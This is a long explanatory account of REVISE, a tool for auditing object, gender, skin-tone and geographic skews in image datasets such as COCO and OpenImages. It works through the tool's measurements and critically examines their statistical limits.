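COCO comes with supercategories, but most datasets don't. OpenImages has nearly 20,000 labels, which is too many to examine one at a time. The 2021 version of REVISE therefore assigns labels to supercategories automatically, using the cosine similarity between their word embeddings. "Kettle", for example, should be closer to "appliance" than to "vehicle". Users see the matches in order of confidence and can change any of them.

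To test this, Wang and colleagues took a random sample of 50 OpenImages labels that the tool had matched to COCO's supercategories. Human checkers judged 44 of the matches (88%) appropriate. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. At 88%, around 2,400 of the 20,000 labels would be in the wrong group. Words with several meanings, such as "mouse", could easily be misgrouped. A surprising total for a supercategory is a good reason to check which labels it contains.

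### Duplicate labels

Counts can also be wrong because the same object is given two labels. In OpenImages, REVISE found objects labelled as both bagel and doughnut, both jaguar and leopard, and both orange and grapefruit. These pairs look alike but are different things, so at least one of the labels is probably a mistake.

One cause is that annotators often look for a single type of object at a time. Someone looking for trumpets may draw a box around a trombone, and someone else looking for trombones then draws another box around it. Datasets that let annotators choose their own words have a related problem, because two people may label the same object "cup" and "mug".

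Wang and colleagues illustrate the duplicate check with examples rather than a formula. A common way to find duplicates in general is to look for boxes that have different labels but nearly the same position, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 5 pixels further to the right, they share 9,500 pixels and together cover 10,500, so their IoU is 0.90. Boxes that overlap this much usually surround the same object, but a window and the curtain in front of it can also have almost identical boxes, and both labels are correct.

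This is a good reason for a person to review the pairs, and Wang and colleagues recommend correcting duplicates by hand. It makes sense to do this before using the other measurements, because otherwise a photograph of one doughnut may count as showing a doughnut next to a bagel.

### Size

REVISE measures an object's size as the share of the image it occupies. It ranks all objects in the dataset by this share and divides them into five classes, with 20% of the objects in each. In COCO, the "extra large" class starts at 9.3% of the image.

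For example, take a bounding box of 200 by 150 pixels in an image of 640 by 480 pixels:

size = (200 × 150) ÷ (640 × 480) = 30,000 ÷ 307,200 = 9.8%

This object barely qualifies as extra large. Doubling the photograph's width and height would not change the result, so REVISE can compare images with different resolutions.

The name "extra large" may be misleading. A box with the same proportions as the image covers more than 9.3% of the image's area when it is about 31% as wide as the image. Many viewers wouldn't call that large, but most objects in COCO are smaller.

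REVISE uses the same size classes for every kind of object, so it can show whether airplanes tend to be larger than other objects. Hoiem and his co-authors defined separate classes for each kind, which couldn't show this. In COCO, 77% of airplanes and 73% of pizzas are extra large. Beds also tend to be large.

A dataset doesn't need to have 20% of every type of object in each size class. People usually photograph pizzas from across a table, and an app that identifies restaurant meals may need a dataset of such pictures. The airplanes are a clearer problem, because a system may well have to recognise them in the sky. An uneven spread of sizes can also be a sign of another skew. COCO, for example, is short of pictures of airplanes in flight, and shrinking its existing airplane pictures would not supply them.

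The boundaries between size classes come from the dataset itself, so COCO's 77% isn't directly comparable with a figure from another dataset, where "extra large" might start at 20% of the image. Bounding boxes also exaggerate the size of thin, diagonal objects, such as a ski at 45 degrees, which fills only a small part of its box.

### Which objects appear together

REVISE calculates how often each pair of object types appears in the same image. Object detectors can use these patterns to identify objects, so they may do worse on unfamiliar combinations of objects.

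In COCO, 43% of the images with food also show a person, but Wang and colleagues found large differences between foods:

| Food | Share of its images that show a person | Compared with all food |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 15% | 0.35 times |
| Carrot | 21% | 0.49 times |
| Orange | 29% | 0.67 times |
| Cake | 55% | 1.28 times |
| Doughnut | 55% | 1.28 times |
| Hot dog | 56% | 1.30 times |

They describe this as people appearing more often with unhealthy food, and suggest collecting more pictures of people with healthier food. The explanation may be innocent, such as birthday parties in the case of cake. Even so, a detector trained on COCO is trained on relatively few images of people eating broccoli.

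As with COCO's ovens and men, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The table compares each food with food in general, whereas Know Your Data compares each pair's frequency with what chance would predict across the whole dataset, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. The direction of the percentage also matters, since a person appears in 55% of the cake images but cake appears in a much smaller share of the images of people.

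The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of object types. The 600 types with bounding boxes in OpenImages form 179,700 pairs. If none were related, about 9,000 would still look significant by chance at the 5% level. The significance tests that Wang's team added in 2021 are for the measurements of people and geography, so surprising pairs of objects, especially rare ones, may be due to chance.

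Co-occurrence counts also leave out anything that nobody labelled. From 2024, other researchers developed ways to find such objects without hand-made labels.

### Variety of scenes

An object can appear alongside many other things but always in the same kind of place. To measure the variety of places, REVISE uses a neural network trained on Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The network assigns every image to one of 16 scene groups.

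REVISE sorts the 365 kinds of scene in Places into broader groups because the individual scenes are too hard to tell apart. Aquariums, church interiors and music studios, for example, all belong to "indoor cultural". Wang and colleagues note that the best network's top prediction was right only 55% of the time, although its top five included the correct answer 85% of the time.

REVISE then calculates the entropy of each object's scene groups, which measures how evenly the object is spread across them:

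H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the object's images that belong to a particular scene group, and the sum covers all the groups in which the object appears. If every image belongs to the same group, the entropy is 0 bits. If the images are spread equally over all 16 groups, it is 4 bits, the maximum. An object with 90% of its images in one group and 10% in another has an entropy of

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

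In COCO, people appear in a wide range of scenes, while almost all baseball gloves are on baseball fields. Someone who trains a model on COCO might therefore want to test it on a picture of a baseball glove on a street.

Errors by the scene network can make an object's surroundings look more varied than they are. Suppose all of an object's images belong to one scene group, so its true entropy is 0, but the network misclassifies 10% of them. If the errors are spread evenly over the other 15 groups, the measured entropy is 0.86 bits.

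Mistakes can also hide variety. The network examines the whole image, including the object, so it might classify a street as a baseball field because a baseball glove is lying there. Wang and colleagues use broad groups, which should reduce the number of errors but also conceals some real differences. For example, an object that appears only in aquariums, churches and music studios would have an entropy of 0 because all three are in the same group.

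The score also depends on the number of images. An object with only five images can't score above 2.3 bits, even if all five belong to different scene groups. It may look less varied than a common object simply because the dataset has few examples of it.

### Variety of appearance

A dataset might have 1,000 chairs that are all much the same, or 1,000 with many different designs. To distinguish these cases, REVISE crops each object to its bounding box and resizes the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding of 64 numbers.

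The farther apart the chairs' embeddings are on average, the more varied the chairs are. A chair adds more variety if its embedding is far from most of the others.

To check whether the distances are meaningful, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of objects from COCO, using a sample size of 500,000:

| Pair of objects | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | 5.91 | 1.44 |
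| Different types in the same supercategory | 6.24 | 1.42 |
| Unrelated types | 6.48 | 1.44 |

The averages are in the expected order, but the differences between them are small compared with the standard deviations. The 2020 version of the paper gave only the distances. The 2021 version added effect sizes of 0.23 for the difference between the first two rows and 0.17 for the difference between the last two, both small by the usual convention.

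Suppose we pick one pair of objects of the same type and a second pair of different types from the same supercategory. If the distances follow a bell curve, the second pair will be further apart only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the objects in the second pair are unrelated, the figure rises only to about 61%.

The distance between two objects is therefore weak evidence of how different they look. Averages over many pairs are more stable, so the measurement may be useful for comparing types of object. But Wang and colleagues also use it to identify the individual objects that contribute most to a type's variety, and their check supports that use much less.

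The check also doesn't test variety directly. It shows that the embeddings contain some information about an object's type, but not that a varied set of chairs scores higher than a uniform one. A better test would be to ask people to rate the variety of several sets of chairs and compare their ratings with the distances.

There are some reasons to expect problems. The network learned from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, none of which is furniture or food. It was trained to give the same answer for every frog, so it may have learned to ignore differences between objects of the same type. Resizing the images to 32 by 32 pixels also removes fine detail and can distort an object's shape.

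The background may affect the results too, because a bounding box usually includes some of it. REVISE reports that furniture in COCO looks more varied in scenes with snow or water than in homes and hotels, but some of that variety may come from the surroundings, such as snow around a chair.

### Searching for missing images

Once users have found a skew, REVISE can suggest web searches to correct it. Each search combines the object with something else, such as another object or a type of scene. COCO's builders used this kind of search to collect images.

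To find smaller airplanes, for instance, REVISE checks which objects and scenes appear with the small airplanes already in COCO. These include surfboards and kites, so it suggests searching for "airplane and surfboard" or "airplane and kite". An airplane in the same picture as a surfboard is likely to be far away and therefore small in the image. Mountains, deserts and open sky are also useful search terms.

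Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions rely on several assumptions. The dataset's builders must have used a search engine, and objects must appear together in search results at roughly the same relative rates as in the dataset. A search for two objects must also return pictures like the ones already in the dataset. But a picture of a train beside a boat might have come from a search for "coastal transit", and searching for "train and boat" might not find similar pictures.

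Knowing the original searches would avoid some of this guesswork, but most datasets don't include them. The researchers tried to recover them with reverse image search, in which a search engine suggests a description for a picture. The descriptions were either too vague, such as "sea" for any scene with water, or too specific, such as an object's exact brand.

They also tried some of the suggestions on Flickr and looked at the top results. Pizzas appeared smaller in the results for "pizza and classroom" than for "pizza and broccoli", where they often filled the image. Trains looked further away when the search included "boat" than when it included "backpack". The examples are encouraging, but the researchers judged them by eye and didn't report how often the method works.

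Some suggestions need adjusting before use. Few photographers tag a picture "indoor cultural", so it is better to search for a specific place, such as a classroom. Suggestions based on rare combinations are also less reliable. If a dataset has only eight pictures of an airplane with a surfboard, and the airplane is small in six of them, the true share of small airplanes in such pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Searching for that combination might therefore return small airplanes much less often than six times in eight.

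Users may also have to choose between the most helpful images and the easiest ones to find. By REVISE's measure, snowy and watery scenes would add the most variety to COCO's images of furniture, but pictures of furniture in such places are rare. Pictures of furniture in homes and hotels are easy to find but add little variety. REVISE plots both factors on a chart, and Wang and colleagues recommend outdoor sports fields and parks as a compromise.

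Adding images can introduce new skews. Many pictures from the search "pizza and broccoli" would leave the dataset with too many images of pizza beside broccoli, so it is safer to combine several searches. The additions may also change who appears in the dataset and which countries it shows. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest rerunning the tool after each round of collection to measure people and places as well as objects.

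## 2020 to 2021: measuring how men and women are portrayed

REVISE can compare pictures of women and men only after someone has labelled the people in them. Wang and colleagues used labels that others had made for other purposes, and every finding about gender depends on the quality of those labels.

### Where the labels come from

For COCO, Wang's team searched the captions for the words "man" and "woman", a rule taken from the 2017 study of bias amplification. For OpenImages, they used existing labels of individual people, such as "boy" and "girl". Both methods record perceived gender, and the caption writers were only describing a picture, not trying to classify anyone.

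Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, checked COCO's caption labels against direct answers from annotators. (The lead author is Dora Zhao, not the Zhao who led the 2017 study.) They selected the 28,315 people in COCO's 2014 validation set of 40,504 images whose bounding boxes covered at least 5,500 pixels. Three paid online workers judged each person's gender and skin tone, and the majority answer became the label.

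The workers labelled 47.4% of the people male and 23.7% female. They marked 26.6% as "unsure", even though the team had already excluded the people who appeared smallest in the images, and reached no agreement on the remaining 2.2%. Workers contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

The caption rule had given a single gender to 5,413 of the images. The workers' labels agreed in 66.3% of these cases and gave the opposite gender in 1.4%. In the other 32.3%, the team concluded that no single gender label was reliable, for instance because the person was too small or the image showed both women and men. The workers' answers gave a single gender to 10,780 images in total, and the caption rule produced the same label for only 3,591 of those.

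About 63% of the workers were men. Pairs of workers of different genders disagreed almost exactly as much as pairs of the same gender, so this imbalance probably had little effect on the labels.

OpenImages later gained more careful labels. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) had annotators draw a box around everyone in an image and describe each person as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Annotators could decline to choose by marking "unknown", and they did so for 39.5% of people, according to the summary of this collection in *Data Cards* (2022). REVISE's findings about OpenImages come from the older labels.

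### Adding skin tone

The 2020 version of REVISE had a set of "gender" measurements. In 2021, the team renamed them "person" measurements, because the tool could now compare any groups of people labeled in a dataset. If the groups have a natural order, as with age or skin tone, REVISE can also test for a trend.

Its skin-tone findings use Dora Zhao's labels for COCO, which follow the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists first used this scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Workers placed 61.0% of the people in the lighter half of the scale and 8.1% in the darker half. Only 226 of the 15,762 images they labelled (1.4%) were of darker-skinned women.

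People with darker skin tend to appear smaller and further from the centre of the image. Wang and colleagues used Jonckheere's test, which checks whether values tend to rise or fall across ordered groups, and found p-values of 0.0000002 for size and 0.014 for distance from the centre.

These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the trend, but they don't measure its strength. Dora Zhao and colleagues give a better idea of that with a classifier trained to tell lighter-skinned from darker-skinned people using only their distance from the centre. Its AUC was 56.6%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so position is a weak clue to skin tone. The trend also leaves out small figures in the background, since nobody labelled the skin tone of people below 5,500 pixels, or about 1.8% of a 640 by 480 pixel image.

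Skin tone is also related to setting in COCO, where lighter-skinned people are more likely to appear in homes and hotels, with beds and couches, and darker-skinned people in outdoor transport scenes, with motorcycles and buses. Dora Zhao's team ran REVISE on the same labels and found that sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appear with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people. Because lighter-skinned people appear in about seven times as many images, each object is nearly twice as likely to appear in an image of a lighter-skinned person as in one of a darker-skinned person.

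These objects are among the most striking, and the overall difference is smaller. The team trained a classifier on the images with everyone covered, and it reached an AUC of only 55.4%. Wang and colleagues also warn that skin tone is a "poor proxy for race", since people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

### Who is prominent in the picture

REVISE measures a person's prominence by the share of the image they take up and their distance from its centre. The reasoning is that viewers usually treat a large, central person as the subject of a picture and a small one near the edge as background.

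For COCO, Wang and colleagues report these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Men | Women | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 0.268 (0.213) | 0.138 (0.148) | 0.71 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.363 (0.218) | 0.510 (0.250) | 0.63 |

By these figures, men take up almost twice as much of the image as women and are closer to its centre. Both effects are between medium and large by the usual convention. The team concluded that women are less likely to be the focus of a picture.

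Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found the opposite. In COCO's training set, women take up 18% of the image on average and men 13%, a statistically significant difference, and OpenImages shows the same pattern. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky worked on both papers and on the skin-tone study.

The 2022 journal version of the REVISE paper still has men as the larger group. Meister and colleagues don't explain the disagreement. Their rule for labels was slightly stricter, requiring a gendered word in two of the five captions instead of one, but it is unknown whether that could reverse the result. Most of the discrepancy is in the figures for men, whose average share is twice as large in one paper as in the other.

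The finding about position is also hard to reconcile with the later paper. If distances from the centre follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.63 should allow a classifier to separate women from men with an AUC of about 67%. Meister and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the position of the centre of each person's box, and its AUC was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The network may have learned poorly, but the result does not support a large difference in position.

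Until someone resolves the conflict, COCO isn't safe to cite as evidence that either gender appears larger. Anyone using the measurement can check it fairly easily by computing the averages themselves and looking at a sample of the images.

### Scenes and groups of objects

To compare settings, REVISE calculates what share of the images of women falls into each of its 16 scene groups, and what share contains an object from each supercategory, such as furniture. It then does the same for men.

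These are shares of each gender's own images, so COCO's surplus of men doesn't distort the comparison. This avoids the problem with ovens in the 2017 study.

In COCO, women appear more often indoors and men outdoors, which matches the stereotype. Images of women also contain more objects from the accessory supercategory, which includes handbags. In OpenImages, REVISE found that cosmetics, dolls and washing machines appear disproportionately with women, and rugby balls, beer and bicycles with men.

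A count of this kind is the same whether a woman is riding a bicycle or standing in a street where one is parked. Wang and colleagues designed their next measurement to separate such cases.

### The distance between a person and an object

REVISE uses distance as a sign of whether someone is interacting with an object. Distance within the image is a poor guide on its own, because two things that are far from the camera can appear close together even if they are several metres apart. The tool therefore adjusts for how large the person and the object appear:

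distance = distance between the two centres ÷ √(person's area × object's area)

Here both areas are shares of the image. Take a person who fills 0.20 of the image and a guitar that fills 0.05, with their centres 0.3 apart:

distance = 0.3 ÷ √(0.20 × 0.05) = 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.0

For guitars, Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 1.61 best separated people who were interacting with the instrument from people who weren't. This person's value is 3.0, so they probably aren't playing. With the same two areas, the value would fall below the threshold only if the centres were less than about 0.16 apart.

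The calculation assumes that all people are the same size in real life, and that all guitars are the same size as each other. Its distances can be compared only within one type of object, because a player is normally much farther from a ball than a reader is from a book.

The best-known result concerns organs (the musical instrument) in OpenImages. They appear with women and men at rates that aren't significantly different, but the distance between person and organ differs significantly by gender. Inspecting the images showed that the men were usually playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room, a difference that counting objects would have missed.

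### How well distance works

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues took images of six types of object from SpatialSense, a dataset about the relative positions of things. They judged by eye whether the person in each image was interacting with the object, then looked for the distance between person and object that best separated the two groups.

| Object | Images | Accuracy | Average distance when interacting | Average distance when not | Threshold |
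|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 107 | 67% | 6.16 | 8.54 | 7.63 |
| Book | 27 | 78% | 2.45 | 4.84 | 3.88 |
| Car | 135 | 71% | 2.94 | 4.59 | 2.74 |
| Dog | 58 | 71% | 1.08 | 2.07 | 0.60 |
| Guitar | 40 | 88% | 0.90 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| Table | 76 | 67% | 1.88 | 3.28 | 2.47 |

Accuracy here is the average of the rate for images with an interaction and the rate for images without one, so guessing gives 50%. For all six objects, the average distance is smaller when the person is interacting with the object, as expected. But the method is wrong about a third of the time for balls and tables. People throw and kick balls from a distance, and they often sit at a table without doing anything with it.

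The true accuracy is probably lower, because the team chose each threshold using the same images on which they measured accuracy. Choosing the best of many thresholds produces a score above 50% even when distance is unrelated to interaction. The expected score from meaningless distances is about 60% with 27 images split evenly between the two groups, and about 55% with 135 images. All six results are above these levels, so distance does contain some information about interaction, but a fair test would set the threshold on one group of images and measure accuracy on another.

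There is also a problem with the formula itself, which is that it overcorrects for distance from the camera. Suppose the photographer in the guitar example moves back until everything appears half as wide and half as tall. The gap between the centres falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the two areas fall to a quarter of what they were:

distance = 0.15 ÷ √(0.05 × 0.0125) = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6.0

A guitarist whose measured distance from the guitar is 1.2 in a close-up would score 2.4 when photographed from twice as far away, and so would no longer count as playing, even though neither the person nor the guitar has moved. Taking the fourth root instead of the square root would fix this, giving about 0.95 in both photos.

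This matters when comparing women and men, because a difference in how closely photographers frame them can look like a difference in what they are doing. If women near organs tend to appear in wider shots, the formula will give them greater distances even if just as many of them are playing.

The researchers also looked at the pictures, which gives the organ finding some support that doesn't depend on the formula. However, they illustrate it with only five images of each gender, and organs were not among the six objects in their test. Guitars, the nearest equivalent, gave the best result, but a guitar is small and its player holds it, while the box around a church organ may include pipes that cover a whole wall.

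Surprising results can also arise by chance, since about 30 of the 600 object types in OpenImages would show a statistically significant difference even if none were connected with gender. Wang and colleagues describe the tool as a way to decide where to look.

### Men and women with the same object

Images of women and images of men can contain the same object at the same distance from the person and still look very different. To find such differences, REVISE trains a classifier to tell the two groups of images apart for one type of object, such as a flower.

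A neural network trained to recognise places turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. REVISE then compresses the embedding until its length is about the square root of the number of images, so 400 images would have about 20 numbers each. Without this step, the classifier could have enough numbers per image to separate almost any two groups, including random ones.

REVISE next fits a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the straight boundary that best divides the two groups. If the classifier can predict the gender label accurately, the two sets of images differ systematically.

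To check that the result isn't due to chance, REVISE repeatedly shuffles the gender labels at random and retrains the classifier. If the classifier does about as well with shuffled labels, it hasn't found a real difference. Shuffling doesn't change the numbers of women and men, so a classifier can't pass this test by always guessing the more common gender.

In OpenImages, the classifier detected differences in images of sports uniforms. Men tended to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while women were more often playing indoor sports such as basketball, or wearing swimsuits. In images with flowers, men tended to appear in formal or official settings, and women in staged photographs or paintings.

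The classifier only gives each image a score, so a person has to look at the pictures to work out what difference it has learned. Wang and colleagues looked at the images it classified correctly with the most confidence. These show the difference most clearly, but a typical picture of a woman with a flower may be much less distinctive. Because the classifier's inputs come from a network trained on places, the method is better at finding differences in setting than in facial expression or pose.

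### Labelling people nobody can identify

All of these measurements depend on the gender labels being correct. REVISE separately checks for labels that annotators had little basis for choosing. It looks for cases where the person's bounding box is smaller than 1,000 pixels or Amazon's face-detection software finds no face in the image.

Among such people with a gender label, most are labelled male. The overall male shares that Meister and colleagues give for the same datasets provide some context:

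| | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Male share where gender is unlikely to be identifiable | 77% | 69% |
| Male share overall | 69.2% | 62.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators seem to "default" to male when they can't tell a person's gender. Judging by the overall shares, the effect looks smaller than 77% suggests, because men would be a clear majority even without this habit. The difference is about 8 percentage points in COCO and 6 in OpenImages.

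Even these differences are approximate, because the samples don't match. For COCO, Meister and colleagues required two captions with a gendered word. Under REVISE's looser rule, the male share is about 71%. For OpenImages, Meister and colleagues used the newer labels and left out images showing people with different gender labels, while Wang's team used the older labels on a random sample of 100,000 images.

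Part of the gap may also exist because men really are more common among distant figures, for example in photographs of football matches. Without knowing who the people are, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from this and how much from guesswork.

Better evidence comes from the scenes in which annotators chose each gender. Among people whose gender was unlikely to be identifiable, Wang and colleagues compared the rates of male and female labels:

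| Scene group | Male labels for each female label |
|---|---|
| Outdoor transportation | 4.5 |
| Indoor transportation | 4.2 |
| Outdoor sports fields and parks | 2.9 |
| Shopping and dining | 1.2 |

Overall, men outnumber women by about 2.2 to 1 in COCO and 1.7 to 1 in OpenImages. The ratio is much higher in transport scenes and much lower in shops and restaurants, which suggests that annotators use the surroundings to guess gender. As an example, Wang's team cites earlier research in which annotators labelled snowboarders male even when a helmet and thick clothing covered the whole person.

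If annotators guess a person's gender from the setting, some of REVISE's findings are partly circular. For example, an annotator might label a tiny figure on a sports field "man", and REVISE would then count that label when measuring how often men appear in such places. The association between men and sport is probably real, but such guesses would exaggerate it.

One remedy is to ignore people who appear too small in an image, but researchers have set different minimum sizes. Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 pixels because earlier experiments found that people need about that many to recognise certain things in colour images. Dora Zhao's team used 5,500 pixels.

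*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) examined gendered labels in Visual Genome, a dataset with many labelled objects per image. Many of the boxes around people were small, which gives annotators' biases more influence because less of the person is visible. The study tried a minimum size of 600 pixels, then instead required at least one person with a gender label to fill 5% of the image. The second rule suits a dataset whose images vary in size, since 600 pixels can be a large part of one image and a tiny part of another.

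*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a direct test of how image size affects gender labels. The researchers resized 1,286 pictures of individual people to various resolutions and used two AI models to predict each person's perceived gender. At 30 pixels on the shorter side, one of the models still matched the human labels 90% of the time.

A box of 30 by 30 pixels contains 900 pixels, which is below REVISE's limit. A small box therefore doesn't always make perceived gender impossible to judge. But the test used pictures that were originally at least 70 pixels on each side, and a shrunken picture of a clearly visible person is easier to interpret than a blurred figure at the back of a crowd. The other criterion has a similar weakness, because software may find no face in a picture of someone seen from behind, even when an annotator can clearly see the person's clothes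 and hair.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators clearer instructions and removing gender labels that clearly have no basis. REVISE lets users change the criteria to set a limit that suits their images.

### Should anyone label gender at all?

A more fundamental objection is that annotators cannot see a person's gender in a photograph and have to infer it from hair, clothes and body. Sorting everyone into "male" and "female" this way mislabels some people and leaves no category for those who are neither. Critics add that using the two categories in research helps to entrench them, because later datasets and tools tend to copy them.

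Wang and colleagues stress that their gender labels describe how other people perceive someone, not the person's identity or sex at birth. They acknowledge that treating gender as fixed categories can cause harm, especially to non-binary people. Meister and colleagues go further, writing that their own setup "reifies the notion of binary gender and grants it legitimacy". They call their classifier a "gender artifact model" to emphasise that they use it only to study datasets, but concede that the name doesn't change what the model is. They oppose using automatic gender recognition in practice.

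They defend the labels as necessary for finding unequal treatment. Without some record of who appears to be a woman, nobody could discover that a dataset rarely shows women playing sport. Schumann and colleagues similarly argue that the newer OpenImages labels are useful in aggregate for checking whether a model works equally well for people who present their gender differently. Even a label that is wrong about someone's identity can help researchers predict how a system will treat people who look like them.

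This is a good argument for using perceived gender to measure how datasets portray women and men, since stereotypes also operate through appearance. But REVISE can't measure the portrayal of groups that have no label. If a dataset contains almost no non-binary people, or shows them only in demeaning ways, REVISE won't detect this unless someone supplies labels that identify them.

Schumann and colleagues decided against a "non-binary" label because annotators can't determine gender identity from an image and would have to rely on stereotypes about what non-binary people look like. Their "unknown" option means only that the picture doesn't contain enough information. The people in the photographs could say how they identify, but most image datasets were built without asking them.

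COCO's gender labels come from its captions. Dora Zhao and colleagues suggest that dataset builders could tell caption writers not to mention gender. This would stop writers from guessing people's gender, but it would also remove the words that researchers have used to detect gender bias in COCO since 2017. To compare how women and men appear, builders would then need to collect separate gender labels, with an option to decline.

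## 2020 to 2021: measuring which places are shown and by whom

Many cameras and phones save the coordinates of every shot, so annotators often don't have to guess location from the picture, as they do with gender. REVISE uses these coordinates to measure how many of a dataset's images come from each place and what those images show. It also estimates whether locals or visitors took them, which is much harder.

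### From locations to a map

REVISE accepts locations as region names, such as "Portugal" or "Nigeria", or as latitude and longitude. It normally places coordinates on a world map. In the 2021 version, users can instead supply their own map in GeoJSON, a common file format for boundaries, to compare the districts of a city, for example.

Most of the findings about countries come from YFCC100M, because nearly half of its files have coordinates. COCO doesn't include locations, but its images came from Flickr, where Wang and colleagues found locations for some of them. REVISE can then combine an image's location with other information, such as the language of its caption or the average income of the district.

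### Images per head of population

The simplest measurement is the number of images from a country divided by its population. A country with 50,000 images and 10 million people has 5 images per 1,000 people. Comparing countries this way implies that all of them should have the same number of images per person, which is sensible for pictures of daily life but perhaps not for pictures of glaciers.

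Dividing image counts by population can change the result considerably. *Which Languages do People Speak on Flickr?* (Koochali, Kalkowski and colleagues, 2016) mapped YFCC100M both ways. By number of images, the prominent places included Brazil, India, China, the United States, Japan, Australia and central Europe. Per person, the main hot spots were the United States, Japan and Europe. REVISE's map has a similar pattern, with very few images from Africa.

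Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, measured the gap on Flickr itself, which supplied the images in COCO, OpenImages and YFCC100M. They searched for the name of each African country and kept the images with coordinates (geotagged images). They then did the same for four European countries, each with about as many people as one of the African countries:

| Country | Population | Geotagged images | Images per 1,000 people | Share of search results with a geotag |
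|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8.75 million | 129,517 | 14.8 | 24% |
| Sierra Leone | 8.30 million | 7,303 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Finland | 5.55 million | 119,901 | 21.6 | 23% |
| Central African Republic | 5.60 million | 2,954 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Slovenia | 2.11 million | 86,630 | 41.1 | 23% |
| Lesotho | 2.10 million | 5,121 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Cyprus | 0.92 million | 77,826 | 84.8 | 21% |
| Djibouti | 0.98 million | 5,179 | 5.3 | 14% |

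Switzerland has 18 times as many geotagged images as Sierra Leone. Across the African countries, the number of images correlated with population (0.41), internet use (0.47) and, most strongly, the size of the economy (0.60).

The last column shows a weakness in any measurement that relies on coordinates. Pictures from the African countries are less likely to have them, so counting only geotagged images exaggerates the gap. If we count every search result, Switzerland's lead over Sierra Leone falls from 18-fold to about 10-fold.

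Missing coordinates can also change how African countries compare with each other. In a longer version of *Flickr Africa* (2023), searches for a country's name plus "people" returned 76,521 results for Rwanda and 12,990 for Burkina Faso. But Burkina Faso had slightly more geotagged images (3,691 to 3,461) because only 4.5% of Rwanda's results had coordinates. Search results without coordinates aren't reliable either. The search for "Chad people" returned 90,915 images, more than the one for Ghana, but many of them probably show men called Chad.

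Tourism can also raise a country's images per head, because the image count includes visitors' pictures but the population doesn't include visitors. This may be why Cyprus has nearly six times as many images per head as Switzerland. A country can therefore look well represented even if few of its residents contributed images.

### What the pictures of a country show

To compare the content of countries' pictures, REVISE uses the tags that Flickr users added to them. For each tag, it calculates

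ratio = tag's share of all tags in the country ÷ tag's share of all tags in the other countries

Wang and colleagues divided a tag's share of one country's tags by its share of the tags elsewhere. The ratio for "wildlife" in Kiribati, a Pacific island state, was 86, as it would be if the tag made up 8.6% of tags there and 0.1% elsewhere. The ratio was 30 for "mosque" in Iran, 20 for "politics" in Egypt and 0.92 for "safari" in the United States.

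A high ratio may reflect the real world. Iran has more mosques than most countries, so a dataset that represented Iran perfectly would also have a high ratio for "mosque". REVISE leaves it to the user to check whether 30 is too high, which requires knowing how common mosques are in Iran and elsewhere. In 2026, researchers compared image counts with real-world counts.

Real differences between places can't explain some ratios. The 2020 version of the paper reported a ratio of 76 for "men" in North Korea, an example the later version left out. Men are not 76 times as common there as elsewhere, so the ratio must come from what photographers chose to photograph or which tags they used.

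The ratios also depend on who tags the pictures. Wang and colleagues used a list of 1,540 English tags from an earlier competition, which excluded many pictures with tags in other languages. A picture taken in Isfahan would affect Iran's ratios if a British tourist tagged it in English from this list, but not if an Iranian tagged it only in Persian.

Another problem is that REVISE pools the tags from all the other countries, so countries with many pictures dominate the comparison. For every country except the United States, "elsewhere" is weighted heavily towards American photographs. To compare Iran with a typical country, one could calculate the tag's share in each country separately and average the results.

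Small countries are also much more likely to have significant high ratios than significant low ones. Suppose a tag makes up 1 in 1,000 tags worldwide. A country with 1,000 tags should have about one example. Finding none isn't significant, because that would happen 37% of the time by chance, but 86 examples would be far too many to explain by chance. A country with 10 million tags should have about 10,000 examples, give or take 100, so even 9,200, a ratio of 0.92, is highly significant.

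Most of the significant under-representations that REVISE found in YFCC100M were in the United States. Wang and colleagues explain that it was the only country with enough images for the test to detect significant gaps. The gaps in other countries are probably larger but go undetected, so the result doesn't show that the dataset neglects American life in particular.

High ratios that are statistically significant can also mislead, because this kind of test treats every tag as independent evidence. One birdwatcher who uploads 86 pictures from a single trip can give a small country a very high ratio for "wildlife". Counting photographers instead of pictures would reduce this problem.

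### One word for different things

A tag can be equally common in two regions but appear on pictures that look completely different. REVISE checks for this with the same kind of classifier that it uses to compare men and women with the same object. The classifier predicts which of 17 subregions, such as Eastern Asia, an image with the tag came from. The subregions follow a United Nations scheme. If each had the same number of images, random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

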